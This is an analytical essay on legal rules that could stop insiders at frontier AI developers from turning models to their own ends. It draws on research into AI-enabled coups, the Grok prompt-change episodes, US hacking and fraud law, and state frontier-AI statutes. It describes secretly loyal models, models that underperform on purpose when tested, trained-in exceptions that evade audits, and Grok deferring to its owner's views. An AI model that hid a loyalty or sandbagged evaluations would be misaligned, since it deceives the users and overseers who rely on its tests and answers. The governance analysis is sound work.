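# Legal rules against insiders seizing control of frontier AI developers' models

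## How a few people inside an AI company could turn its models to their own ends

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and a few people at each one decide what the models learn to do, who may use them and under what restrictions. Legal rules against insider seizure would stop such people, whether a chief executive, a founder or a few engineers, from secretly using the models for their own ends. Most of the rules under discussion are familiar from banking and other regulated industries: approval by more than one person, records that nobody can secretly alter, outside audits, disclosure to government, protection for employees who report misconduct, and duties on company directors.

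California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most capable models, the European Union has the AI Act, and bills are pending in the US Congress. How far these laws and bills apply to an insider depends on what the insider changes, how many others have to take part, and who would notice.

### What an insider can change

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The US state laws count a broadly trained model as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10^26 computing operations to train it. Companies that train such models are frontier developers, and the state laws put most duties on the "large" ones, which have more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

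A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights. When a user types a question, software combines the text with the weights in a long series of calculations to produce a reply. Training sets the weights. A computer runs enormous quantities of text through the model, compares its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Later rounds of training use smaller and more carefully chosen material to reward the behavior the company wants, such as answering helpfully or refusing to help with a weapon. Some companies describe this behavior in a document called a "model spec" and train the model to follow it.

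The staff who run the training systems can change a model's weights, and so change what the model does for every user at once. This takes skill, computing power and time, and several colleagues normally see the work. The result is hard to inspect because the weights are a list of numbers, and no one can read a purpose directly from them.

Standing instructions, or the system prompt, are much easier to change. They are ordinary sentences that the company places before every conversation to tell the model, for example, what tone to take or which sources to distrust. Users do not see them unless the company publishes them. An employee with permission can edit them in minutes without retraining the model, and a colleague can undo the edit just as fast.

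A model's safeguards are partly refusals trained into its weights and partly separate software that blocks or flags dangerous requests. The people who administer the service decide which users that software covers.

Executives give orders to the people who do this work, grant permissions, and decide which projects get computing power, but a chief executive rarely does the work personally.

### Stronger and less restricted versions stay inside

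Employees of AI companies can use better versions of models than the public can. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, pointed out that companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and that employees can work with "helpful-only" models, which have few safety guardrails. They expected companies to hold back the most dangerous abilities, such as advanced hacking or military research, for much longer, for good safety reasons. A head start of a few months is worth more when the technology is advancing faster.

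By late 2026, AI companies had come to use their own models heavily for internal work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) compiles developers' own disclosures about their AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. Anthropic had roughly 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merged. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

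People review very little of what AI agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that those 50 represent around 0.0001% of all agent activity, or less. Senior people, such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees, still decide whether to start a costly training run or deploy a model. *Handoff* focuses on the risk that the agents themselves will slip from human control. The same figures are also relevant to the risk of a person seizing control, because agents now do work that once required many employees, while a few senior people keep authority over the agents.

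### The check that AI removes

Seizing power used to require many helpers. A dictator needs soldiers, civil servants to carry out decisions, and a workforce to keep the economy going, and any of them may refuse, stall or warn somebody. Davidson and colleagues regard ordinary people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as one of history's main checks on power. They argue that sufficiently advanced AI removes this check, because a leader could replace the people who might refuse with systems that do not.

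The same reasoning applies inside an AI company. In April 2025, when their work appeared, giving a prominent model a hidden purpose would have taken so much technical labour that colleagues would very probably have noticed. Once AI systems do the research and write the code, a chief executive could give them the whole job, and no other person would need to know.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a few people could turn AI models to their own ends, two of which involve the models' loyalty. "Loyalty" here describes what a model reliably does and implies nothing about feelings. An AI workforce with a singular loyalty openly obeys one institutional leader, whatever the law or the institution's purposes may require. Davidson and colleagues worry about this most in armed forces and governments, whose leaders they also count among the possible usurpers, but they think a chief executive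 could easily demand it in a private company. A model with a secret loyalty has been trained to advance a particular person's or group's interests without disclosing this, and would appear to serve the institution that uses it.

The remaining danger is that a few people might have exclusive access to unmatched capabilities in hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design. The authors estimate that if AI systems become as efficient as the human brain by 2030, the largest company could run between a million and ten billion copies at once. The chief executive might demand unmonitored access to such a system while staff have only restricted use, arguing, for example, that this would raise productivity or reduce the company's legal liability. Employees would find that hard to prevent even if they wanted to.

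These dangers reinforce one another. An executive whose AI workforce is openly obedient can order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Those models could pass the loyalty on to successors they help design, and one of these could eventually be deployed in a ministry or a weapons system. A secretly loyal model could also underperform on purpose when outsiders test it, to hide how capable it is. The fear is that this ends in a coup, carried out with military systems that have a hidden loyalty, by hacking military systems, or with drones the company has secretly built. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening.

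Most people who misuse a model would have smaller aims, at least at first. Davidson and colleagues think that in the most plausible scenarios, someone initially wants a much more moderate amount of power. This matters for the law because the early steps may look like ordinary management, such as a reorganisation, a change of access rights or a confidential project.

The argument is conditional. Davidson and colleagues wrote that all three dangers require AI far more capable than that of 2025, and they made no claim about how many executives would try such a thing. Part of that condition is now closer to being met. According to figures that Pistillo and colleagues assembled, AI agents do most of the coding at Anthropic and lead 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026, although humans still set the larger directions. Davidson and colleagues think competition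 between several companies of similar strength would lower the risk but not remove it.

It is less certain whether auditors could detect a hidden loyalty. Davidson and colleagues concede that methods for finding hidden loyalties will improve too, and that hiding one may not be inherently easier than finding it. They worry that auditors will have weaker AI than the company they audit, or will see too little of the model and its training data.

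A leader strong enough to abuse the models may also be strong enough to abolish any safeguard against it. The paper acknowledges this, but argues that a company head cannot cancel government oversight or the terms of a government contract alone, and that many potential usurpers are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. Its proposals range from approval by several people to audits and wider sharing of capabilities, and it compares the forms that such rules can take. A company can easily adopt or drop an internal policy, whereas a law is hard to pass and hard to remove. The paper adds that some dangerous steps, such as inserting a secret loyalty into a model, may not be illegal now and would need their own prohibition.

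### Four test cases

Laws turn on definitions, and four words need fixing before any statute can be held up against these dangers.

An insider is a person whose position in the company gives them access to its models, or authority over those who have access. This includes engineers with the right credentials, executives, founders and controlling shareholders. A burglar or a foreign hacker is not an insider, but a foreign agent on the payroll is. Senior insiders pose a greater risk. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, singles out senior executives and technical leads because they can reach the training systems and the helpful-only models, can get around security and monitoring, and will be among the last whose jobs AI takes over. Pistillo and colleagues also treat misaligned AI agents as a kind of insider, but approval rules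 and directors' duties bind people, so "insider" means a person where those rules are concerned.

Control means the practical power to determine what a model does or whom it serves, and a person's control may not match their formal authority. A junior employee who can edit a public chatbot's system prompt controls the chatbot for as long as the edit stands, even with no authority over it. A board of directors may have full authority but no way to know what the model's weights contain.

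The most useful definition of "secret" comes from *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). A loyalty is secret if nobody has disclosed it to the model's operators, auditors or users, even if accomplices know about it.

"Own ends" is the hardest of the four terms to define. Every company legitimately trains its models to serve its own commercial interests. An insider turns a model to their own ends when it serves that person or a small group in a way that the company has not adopted as its purpose through its proper procedures. The motive need not be financial. Davidson and colleagues mention ideology and the sincere belief that a catastrophe will follow unless the right person takes charge as possible motives. They suggest one workable test for private companies: AI should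 not help executives undermine the board's or shareholders' ability to oversee them.

Four invented cases put these definitions to work.

In the hidden-loyalty case, a chief executive has two engineers train the company's next model to favour the executive. The change is in the model's weights, and only those three people know about it. To the board, customers and authorities, the model looks normal. Any harm may come years later or not at all.

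In the private-use case, an executive's small team targets rivals and officials with an unreleased model that lacks safeguards. The team might use it to search for weaknesses in a competitor's computers or to assemble damaging material on a regulator. Because nobody alters the model or releases anything, the only traces are in the company's own systems.

In the instruction-change case, a single employee quietly alters a public chatbot's standing instructions without permission. The change is crude and easily reversed, but it reaches every user within minutes.

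In the open-direction case, a controlling founder publicly orders the model to reflect the founder's politics, and the staff comply. This case is at the edge of the subject because the founder may be using the company's most powerful asset for personal ends, but has deceived nobody and bypassed no procedure. A law against it would also come close to regulating a publisher's opinions. Kwon and colleagues treat such overt loyalties as a separate matter that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny can perhaps deal with.

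### The record of xAI's Grok

Three of the four cases roughly resemble events in 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its chatbot, Grok, answers users on the social network X, which Musk also owns.

In February 2025, users discovered a new line in Grok's system prompt instructing the model to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (Nolan 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee*). Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, replied on X that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk had no part in the change. The company reversed it as soon as users pointed it out.

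This closely matches the instruction-change case, except that the change became public. xAI let users read its prompts, and Babuschkin took the discovery as proof that the system worked. Outsiders did catch the change quickly, but no colleague had stopped it. The claim that one employee acted alone rests on Babuschkin's posts, and xAI did not name anyone. The change benefited Musk and Trump, though by the company's account Musk had not asked for it. A law that covered only changes ordered by the person who benefits would not have covered this one.

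A similar incident followed three months later, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, when someone made what xAI called an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of its Grok bot on X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reproduced the company's statement, which said that the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had violated xAI's internal policies and core values. For several hours, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one from a baseball podcast about a shortstop's statistics.

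xAI's explanation this time contained an admission. The company already had a review process for prompt changes, and the process "was circumvented in this incident", according to the statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). It promised additional checks so that employees could not alter the prompt without review. It did not say what had become of the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* observed. xAI also posted the system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

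This was another case of someone changing the model's instructions, but this time they bypassed a required review to do it. A review step can't reliably prevent unauthorized changes if one person can skip it. Outsiders caught the change because its effects were absurd. An instruction that subtly slanted answers on one subject, and only when users asked about it, might have lasted much longer.

Some people already suspected that Musk or his lieutenants had adjusted Grok's politics. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that suspicion that week, but also noted that Grok had often contradicted Musk on subjects including immigration and transgender issues. Any attempt to steer the model towards its owner's opinions was therefore not very effective.

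In July 2025 the company acted openly. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that xAI had changed Grok's internal instructions so that the model would assume viewpoints from the media to be biased. *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025), an Associated Press story in The Star, described Musk's deliberate efforts to make Grok challenge what he considers the technology industry's "woke" orthodoxy. These events come closest to the open-direction case, but they fit it only loosely, because the reported instruction was to distrust the press rather than to agree with Musk, and the rightward tilt was the users' interpretation.

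The same Associated Press story also reported that Grok 4, a model xAI had just released, sometimes searched the internet for Musk's opinion before answering contested questions. Willison (2025), an independent AI researcher who had tested the model, described watching it search X for Musk's posts while researching its reply.

xAI did not dispute the finding. In a reply that Willison (2025) quoted a few days later, the company explained that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, reasoned that as an AI it had none. Knowing that it was xAI's product, it then looked up what xAI or Musk had said, in order "to align itself with the company". xAI adjusted the system prompt and published the details. The new prompt stated that this behaviour was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that a fix to the underlying model was in the works, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no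 longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). The wording shows the two layers at work: a sentence in the prompt could suppress the habit within days, but the habit itself came from the weights.

Grok's behaviour had effects similar to those of a hidden loyalty, since a widely used model deferred to one man, its owner, on political questions and nobody had told the users. On the available evidence, though, its origin was different. The company called the behaviour unintended, no one has shown that anybody trained the model to do it, and Grok carried out the searches in plain view. A law that required proof of intent would not apply on this evidence, while a law based only on behaviour would cover accidents and plots alike.

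There are no known cases of insiders privately using a model for their own ends. In each of the Grok episodes, the public could read the prompt or see the answers. The public could see neither if an executive's team ran an unreleased model on the company's own computers, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence that none has occurred.

### The case that secret loyalties are serious but addressable

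In *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of their paper, Kwon and colleagues note that frontier models now serve millions of military personnel on classified networks, support military targeting, write and review a good deal of production code, and increasingly automate the development of their successors. The more such work a model does, the more an ambitious person gains by covertly influencing it. The paper names an executive at an AI company as one possible beneficiary, or "principal", alongside hostile states and other powerful actors.

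The paper's definition requires that someone deliberately caused the model to favour the principal. On xAI's account, Grok 4 therefore doesn't meet it, and the paper uses Grok 4 only to illustrate what undisclosed deference to one person can look like in a deployed product, "whether deliberate or not". Experiments provide stronger evidence. Researchers have already built small models with narrow secret loyalties, which testing from outside can miss. The experiments used openly available models, and the paper says nobody yet knows whether current methods could produce the broader kind of loyalty, in which a model judges for itself when and how to help its principal.

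They call the threat addressable because a secret loyalty has a particular beneficiary, which makes it easier to look for than misbehaviour in general. Investigators can list likely beneficiaries, including the company's own chief executive, and check whether the model treats any of them differently from comparable people, though the list may omit the right person.

Kwon and colleagues argue that secret loyalties, unlike overt ones, need technical solutions because they are designed to evade governance and public scrutiny. But the evasion they describe concerns scrutiny of the finished model. Somebody still has to give the order, get access to the training systems and use the computing power, and legal rules can reach those acts whether or not anyone can later detect the loyalty in the model's weights. Kwon and colleagues' own advice to developers also goes beyond technical measures. They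 recommend "zero-trust governance" for access to the training process, under which nobody gets access on the strength of rank alone, and they explicitly apply it to executives.

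## What general criminal law already forbids, and whether it can bind the model

Fraud, hacking, theft and rebellion are already crimes, whatever tool the criminal uses. The strongest argument against new rules for AI companies is therefore that a special statute would add paperwork and forbid nothing new. That argument depends on three assumptions: that the existing offences fit what an insider does, that they apply before the damage is irreversible, and that somebody finds out in time to prosecute. These assumptions are fairly safe for an engineer who sells the weights to a foreign government, but much less so for a chief executive who misuses a model already under their control.

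### Permission to enter is enough

The US federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (18 U.S.C. 1030). Its official text, the Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *18 USC 1030*, repeatedly refers to access "without authorization" and "exceeding authorized access". Unlike someone with a stolen password, an insider normally has some authorization, so a prosecutor has to show that the insider exceeded it. The Act defines this as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter".

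The Supreme Court interpreted that definition in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), its first serious look at the statute according to Mann's *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had a valid login to a database of licence plates. He looked up a plate for money, although his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him under the Act, and the Supreme Court reversed the conviction six to three.

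The majority relied heavily on the word "so", reading "entitled so to obtain" to cover any information a person may get through a computer they have permission to use, whatever their reasons. Willamette Law Online's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) summarises the rule as not covering improper purposes. The majority's reading also made the Act's two phrases consistent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *SCOTUS Limits Reach of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2021) explains that both now involve a "gates-up-or-down" test of whether a person has permission to enter a system or part of it. An insider still breaks the law by going into files, folders or databases that are off-limits, according to the holding in SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*.

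The majority worried that the government's reading could make every breach of common workplace rules against using work computers for private errands a federal crime. Guilt would also have depended on whether an employer had worded its policy as a limit on use or on access, an objection that appears in Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law*.

The executive in the private-use case is in a better position than Van Buren, who broke his employer's rule, because the executive makes the rules. If the executive has authority to decide who may use the unreleased model and adds the team to the list, every member's access is authorized. The Act then does not cover what they do with the model on the company's own computers. Its separate offence of computer fraud also requires unauthorized or excessive access, so the executive's permission rules that out too. The offence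 exempts a person who gains only computer use worth $5,000 or less in a year, according to the text in WIPO Lex, a United Nations database of laws. A team running a frontier model for months would far exceed that limit, but losing the exemption does not make their access unauthorized.

The legal position changes when the team uses the model against other people's computers. People who direct the model to break into a competitor's network commit a crime, even if the attempt fails. Much of the preparation is lawful, such as having the model study the competitor's public software for flaws, rank the likely targets, or compile a file on a regulator from public records. Using that file to threaten the regulator can be a crime, though.

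A board could make the unrestricted model off-limits to anyone acting alone by adopting a rule that no single person can unlock it and having engineers build that rule into the system. An executive who got around the lock would then be entering an off-limits area. It is less clear whether a written policy alone would be enough. The digital-rights group EFF thinks most of the Court's opinion points towards requiring a technical barrier, although a footnote complicates this reading. A rule that only restricted the purposes for which people could use the model would probably fail, because the Court refused to treat a ban on opening a database for the wrong reasons as a limit on access.

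An insider who changes a model may commit a separate offence under the Act, which punishes anyone who knowingly sends a program, code or command and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorization. "Damage" includes any impairment to the integrity of data, a program or a system. The authorization must cover the damage itself, not just logging in. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of an IT manager who had full access to his employer's systems and deleted files before he resigned.

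The employee in the instruction-change case is arguably in the same position, if a slanted prompt counts as impaired integrity. If the company had a review process like the one that somebody at xAI circumvented in May 2025, a prosecutor could more easily show that the company had not authorized the change. In the hidden-loyalty case, the engineers would answer that their chief executive had approved the training. A prosecutor could reply that no chief executive has authority to corrupt the company's product in secret, but a court would have to decide that question of corporate authority before it could convict anyone of hacking.

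*Van Buren* interprets only the federal Act. California also punishes anyone who knowingly accesses a computer and uses its data "without permission", and a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Christensen* (2015) that the California law can cover misuse by someone with a valid password. That makes ordinary employees easier to prosecute, but it makes less difference to an executive, because permission comes from the company and the executive usually acts on its behalf.

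### Theft and fraud laws protect property

To prove trade-secret theft under 18 U.S.C. 1832, a prosecutor must show that the defendant knowingly took, copied or received a trade secret without authorization. The defendant must also have intended the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or known that the theft would harm the owner. Weights qualify if the company takes reasonable measures to keep them secret. A related offence, economic espionage, applies when the thief intends to benefit a foreign government, economically or otherwise. Both offences cover attempts and conspiracies, so investigators can step in before the weights leave the company.

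The offence fits none of the four test cases well. The team in the private-use case leaves the model where it is and has permission to use it, and an advantage over a regulator is not clearly an economic benefit. The offence would fit if the executive copied the weights to a private server to start a rival business. The insiders in the hidden-loyalty and instruction-change cases add something to the model without taking anything, and the founder in the open-direction case takes nothing either.

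Wire fraud (18 U.S.C. 1343) is broader. It requires a scheme to obtain money or property through a material falsehood, an intent to defraud, and an interstate electronic communication that advances the scheme. The scheme need not succeed. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that lying to get someone to agree to a deal can be fraud even if the liar does not intend to cause a financial loss. So a chief executive who has the company assure buyers that its model favours nobody, knowing this is false, could commit wire fraud before the model harms any of them.

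The executive would argue in defence that the aim was influence, not the buyers' money. In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), New Jersey officials had lied to close lanes leading to a busy bridge, in order to punish a local mayor. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned their fraud convictions because the scheme did not aim to obtain property, and the staff time it wasted was only a by-product. Company revenue gives prosecutors a stronger case than they had in *Kelly*, but a deception inside the company that involved no sale would closely resemble *Kelly*.

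Disloyalty can itself be a form of fraud when it deprives an employer of an employee's "honest services". In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), a case about the energy company Enron, the Supreme Court limited this kind of fraud to bribes and kickbacks. An executive who secretly serves their own interests does not commit it unless somebody is paying them to do so. Directors and officers also owe the company duties, but breaches are mainly a matter for civil courts.

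Securities fraud requires a deceptive statement or scheme connected with the purchase or sale of securities, on a point that matters to investors, and a guilty state of mind. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company's failure to mention something violates the ban on misleading statements only if the omission makes something it did say misleading. An executive who falsely tells investors that the company checks its models for hidden loyalties could therefore be liable, while one who never raises the subject probably would not be. The open-direction case involves no deception, so neither kind of fraud applies.

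### Conspiracy requires a second person

Conspiracy is the first offence to apply. Under 18 U.S.C. 371, two or more people commit it when they agree to commit a federal crime and one of them takes any step towards it, such as renting a server. In the private-use case, a team that agrees to break into a competitor's network is guilty once a member takes such a step, even if no one has yet accessed the network.

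The chief executive and two engineers in the hidden-loyalty case have also made an agreement, but it must have a criminal aim to count as conspiracy to commit an offence, and Davidson and colleagues warned that inserting a secret loyalty may not be a crime. The same statute also covers conspiracy to defraud the United States. The Supreme Court held in *Hammerschmidt v. United States* (1924) that this includes obstructing a lawful function of government by deceit, even if the government loses no property. The three could commit this offence if they plan to present a secretly loyal model to the Defense Department as neutral. This charge may be the best fit for the hidden-loyalty case, but only if they mean to deceive the US government.

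AI weakens conspiracy law because a model is not a legal person. An executive who has AI agents do the engineers' work is therefore not conspiring with anyone.

Seditious conspiracy (18 U.S.C. 2384) has the same limit and one more. Two or more people must agree to overthrow the government by force, to levy war against it, or to use force to oppose its authority, block its laws or seize its property. The agreement alone is enough, so a team that planned a coup with hijacked military drones would be guilty as soon as it agreed on the plan. The maximum sentence is twenty years. None of the four test cases meets this definition, because nobody in them has agreed to use force. Gaining power through blackmail, persuasion or secretly loyal models in government departments may involve no force, and it is uncertain whether disabling a military network by hacking would count as force.

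One person can commit the separate crime of rebellion or insurrection, but only if there is a rebellion. Treason by levying war applies even less well. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in *Ex parte Bollman* (1807) that it requires an actual assembly of men, and a coup carried out by machines would hardly meet that requirement.

A lone insider who takes a substantial step towards committing some of these crimes may still be guilty of attempt. Removing a model's safeguards, reserving computing power and choosing a loyal team would rarely amount to such a step, since each has an innocent explanation. The threat of punishment is also a poor deterrent to someone who expects to gain influence over the prosecutors. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) lists the prospect of a pardon among the reasons why later punishment restrains officials only weakly, and an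 executive with political allies could also hope for a pardon.

### Models that refuse illegal orders

The threat of prison may not stop the person, but the model might still refuse. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that AI agents serve the people who instruct them, but refuse illegal orders and refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. The paper takes this idea from the law on human agents, such as employees, who have a duty to obey only lawful instructions and are personally liable for crimes they commit on a superior's orders.

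The article calls the alternative an "AI henchman", an agent that breaks the law whenever this serves the person it works for. A henchman would often behave well, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. *Law-Following AI* warns that there may be a market for them. In the private-use case, a henchman would break into the competitor's network if it expected to get away with it. A law-following model would refuse, even if the order came from the executive who controls it. Such refusals would restore some of the check that Davidson and colleagues fear AI will remove.

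O'Keefe et al. propose treating AI agents as "legal actors", with duties but no rights of their own. They argue that a knife bears no blame for a stabbing, but if it could tell that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its own blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. Hernandez Delgado's critical assessment, *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), looks for precedents in existing law, including Spain's.

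Many crimes also require intent or knowledge. O'Keefe et al. suggest that courts could infer these from an agent's instructions, the information it received and its written reasoning, or that a separate code for AI could drop that requirement. Some workshop participants objected that this would draw attention away from developers. O'Keefe et al. reply that developers and users should have a duty to ensure their agents follow the law.

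### What a statute could require

O'Keefe et al. sketch duties for people who develop, possess, deploy or use AI agents. Developers might have to take reasonable care that their agents follow the law, and anyone who knowingly used an agent that didn't follow the law could be liable. The sample rule most important for a secret team inside a company is a ban on knowingly possessing a law-breaking agent, with listed exceptions, because it applies even if nobody outside the company ever uses the model. The exceptions would be hard to draft because safety researchers have good reasons to work with models that refuse nothing, and an executive could claim to be doing the same.

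A legislature could enforce these duties after a violation, through damages or through civil penalties that apply even if nobody suffers harm. It could also require agents to reach a minimum score on a test of law-following before deployment. A weaker rule would require developers to disclose which laws their agents are instructed to follow and how reliably the agents follow them. Some developers already give such instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025, for example, requires models to comply with applicable laws, but OpenAI can change that rule.

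O'Keefe et al. are much more confident about advance requirements for government than for private companies. Government officials often have immunity from lawsuits, so prevention matters more in their case. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025) applies the argument specifically to agents that wield government power. For private developers, O'Keefe et al. are unsure which advance requirements are justified, and they worry that a badly designed approval system would burden innovation and personal liberty. A statute that adopted only their firmest recommendation would therefore cover a government department's agents but not those inside the company that made them.

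Some workshop participants thought that liability and market pressure could restrain private companies enough. Others, according to Lawfare, doubted this because insurers would bear much of the cost, and insurance does not seem to have improved security practices in the similar field of cybersecurity. Neither view accounts for an executive who hides the misuse from both the company and the public.

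### When the trainers are the problem

A requirement to train models to follow the law depends on the people who train them. In the hidden-loyalty case, the engineers could leave the model's ordinary refusals in place and train in an exception for the chief executive. An examiner who tried a thousand illegal requests would see only refusals unless one happened to trigger the exception. The insiders could also keep a second copy of the model with the restraint trained out, and a certificate for the public version would not be evidence of how that copy behaves.

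O'Keefe et al. concede that nobody knows how to make an AI system reliably obey any chosen set of constraints. They see this as the main reason agents may break the law, ahead of developers not trying to prevent it. They hope research into models' inner workings will eventually show what a model is disposed to do. They also suggest computer chips that run only certified agents, and government agents that refuse to deal with uncertified ones. Such chips might stop the second copy if the company's own computers used them, but they would not stop a certified model with an exception that the test had missed. The proposal is better suited to accidental training failures than to sabotage by the trainers.

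### Unclear law and lawful orders

Models can now do a good deal of legal reasoning. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, but by spring 2025 OpenAI's o3 had earned several A+ grades, according to Lawfare. The harder problem is that the law often has no single clear answer. Participants at the workshop asked whether a model should follow the text of a statute or its purpose, and how strictly it should apply rules that people seldom enforce. The model has to refuse often enough to be a safeguard, but not so often that it is of little use.

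O'Keefe et al. discuss having agents predict how a court would rule, assuming no one bribes the judge or hides evidence. They admit that this gives little guidance on rules that never come before a court. More broadly, they reply that the law, unlike ethics, has agreed sources and established ways to settle disputes. They would start with the most important rules, such as core criminal and constitutional law, and might let agents take some legal risk. They also warn that if the model's conduct depends on the courts, one judge's ruling could change how every such agent behaves. Panels of judges drawn at random from around the country could reduce this danger.

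An executive can get around the rule more easily by misstating the facts than by arguing about the law. For example, testing a competitor's defences is a crime unless the competitor has agreed to it, and the model may have only the executive's word that it has. The executive can also divide a criminal project into tasks that each look harmless.

A law-following model also carries out lawful orders, even when they are disloyal to the company. If no law forbids training a secret loyalty into a model, a law-following research agent has no legal ground to refuse to help. It would also compile the file on the regulator and adopt the founder's politics. Some workshop participants preferred to give AI systems fiduciary duties, like those a trustee owes a beneficiary, towards a broad group that might include the general public. An agent with such duties might refuse to help with the hidden training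 because the training betrays the company and its customers, whether or not it is a crime. But the agent would have to weigh conflicting duties, and somebody would have to decide whose interests count.

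## Which harms the California, New York and Illinois laws cover

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring companies that train frontier models to plan for certain dangers, assess them, and report some events to the state. These laws apply earlier than criminal law, which usually deals with the person who commits a crime after the fact. None of the three makes it an offence to create such a danger, and the main duties apply only to dangers that fit the statutory definitions. If an insider's misuse of a model falls outside those definitions, the company has no duty under these laws to plan for it or report it.

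### How the three laws came to match

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It took effect at the start of 2026. New York and Illinois copied most of their definitions from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its entire text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Hochul and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed on a compromise that used much of California's text and kept several New York provisions. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New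 York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Published summaries disagree about New York's thresholds because the law has been amended. Maginative's *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting Frontier AI Risks* gives a harm threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and says that the bill applies only to companies that spent at least $100 million on training a frontier model. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) also reports a $100 million cost test. Both describe the June 2025 bill, whose text was repealed and replaced by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The harm threshold is now death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The amendment also dropped the training-cost test, and a developer now counts as large if it and its affiliates had more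 than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. California uses the same figures, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the two states define catastrophic risk identically.

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 on 29 May 2026 and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law built on the same core template. The law itself, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats California's definitions of harm almost word for word. The three laws differ mainly in their dates and outer limits.

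| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the safety framework and audit from 2028 |
| Territorial limit | None stated | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | None stated for most duties |
| Special exceptions | Duties that strictly conflict with a federal contract | Academic research at accredited New York universities, and the state's Empire AI consortium | Neither of these |
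| Official advice on updating the law | Yearly, from 2027 | Yearly, from 2028 | Yearly, from 2029 |

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

All three laws define a catastrophic risk as a significant and foreseeable danger that a very large harm will result in material part from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three listed things.

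The word "use" extends the definition to models that the public never sees. The laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so "use" must cover something more, most likely the company's own internal use. The definition therefore does not automatically exclude a team that works privately with an unreleased model.

The minimum level of harm excludes far more incidents. An incident counts only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes property losses of over $1 billion. Property can be intangible, so stolen designs or source code could count, but a fall in a company's share value does not. If a cyberattack destroyed $300 million worth of a competitor's systems and reduced its market value by $5 billion, only the $300 million would count toward the $1 billion threshold.

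The definition does not include political harm. A manipulated election, a regulator who gives in to blackmail, or a board that has lost control of its company would count only if people also died or property was lost on the required scale. Even a successful seizure of power might injure nobody. California's legislature listed the dangers it had in mind, including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but did not list concentration of power.

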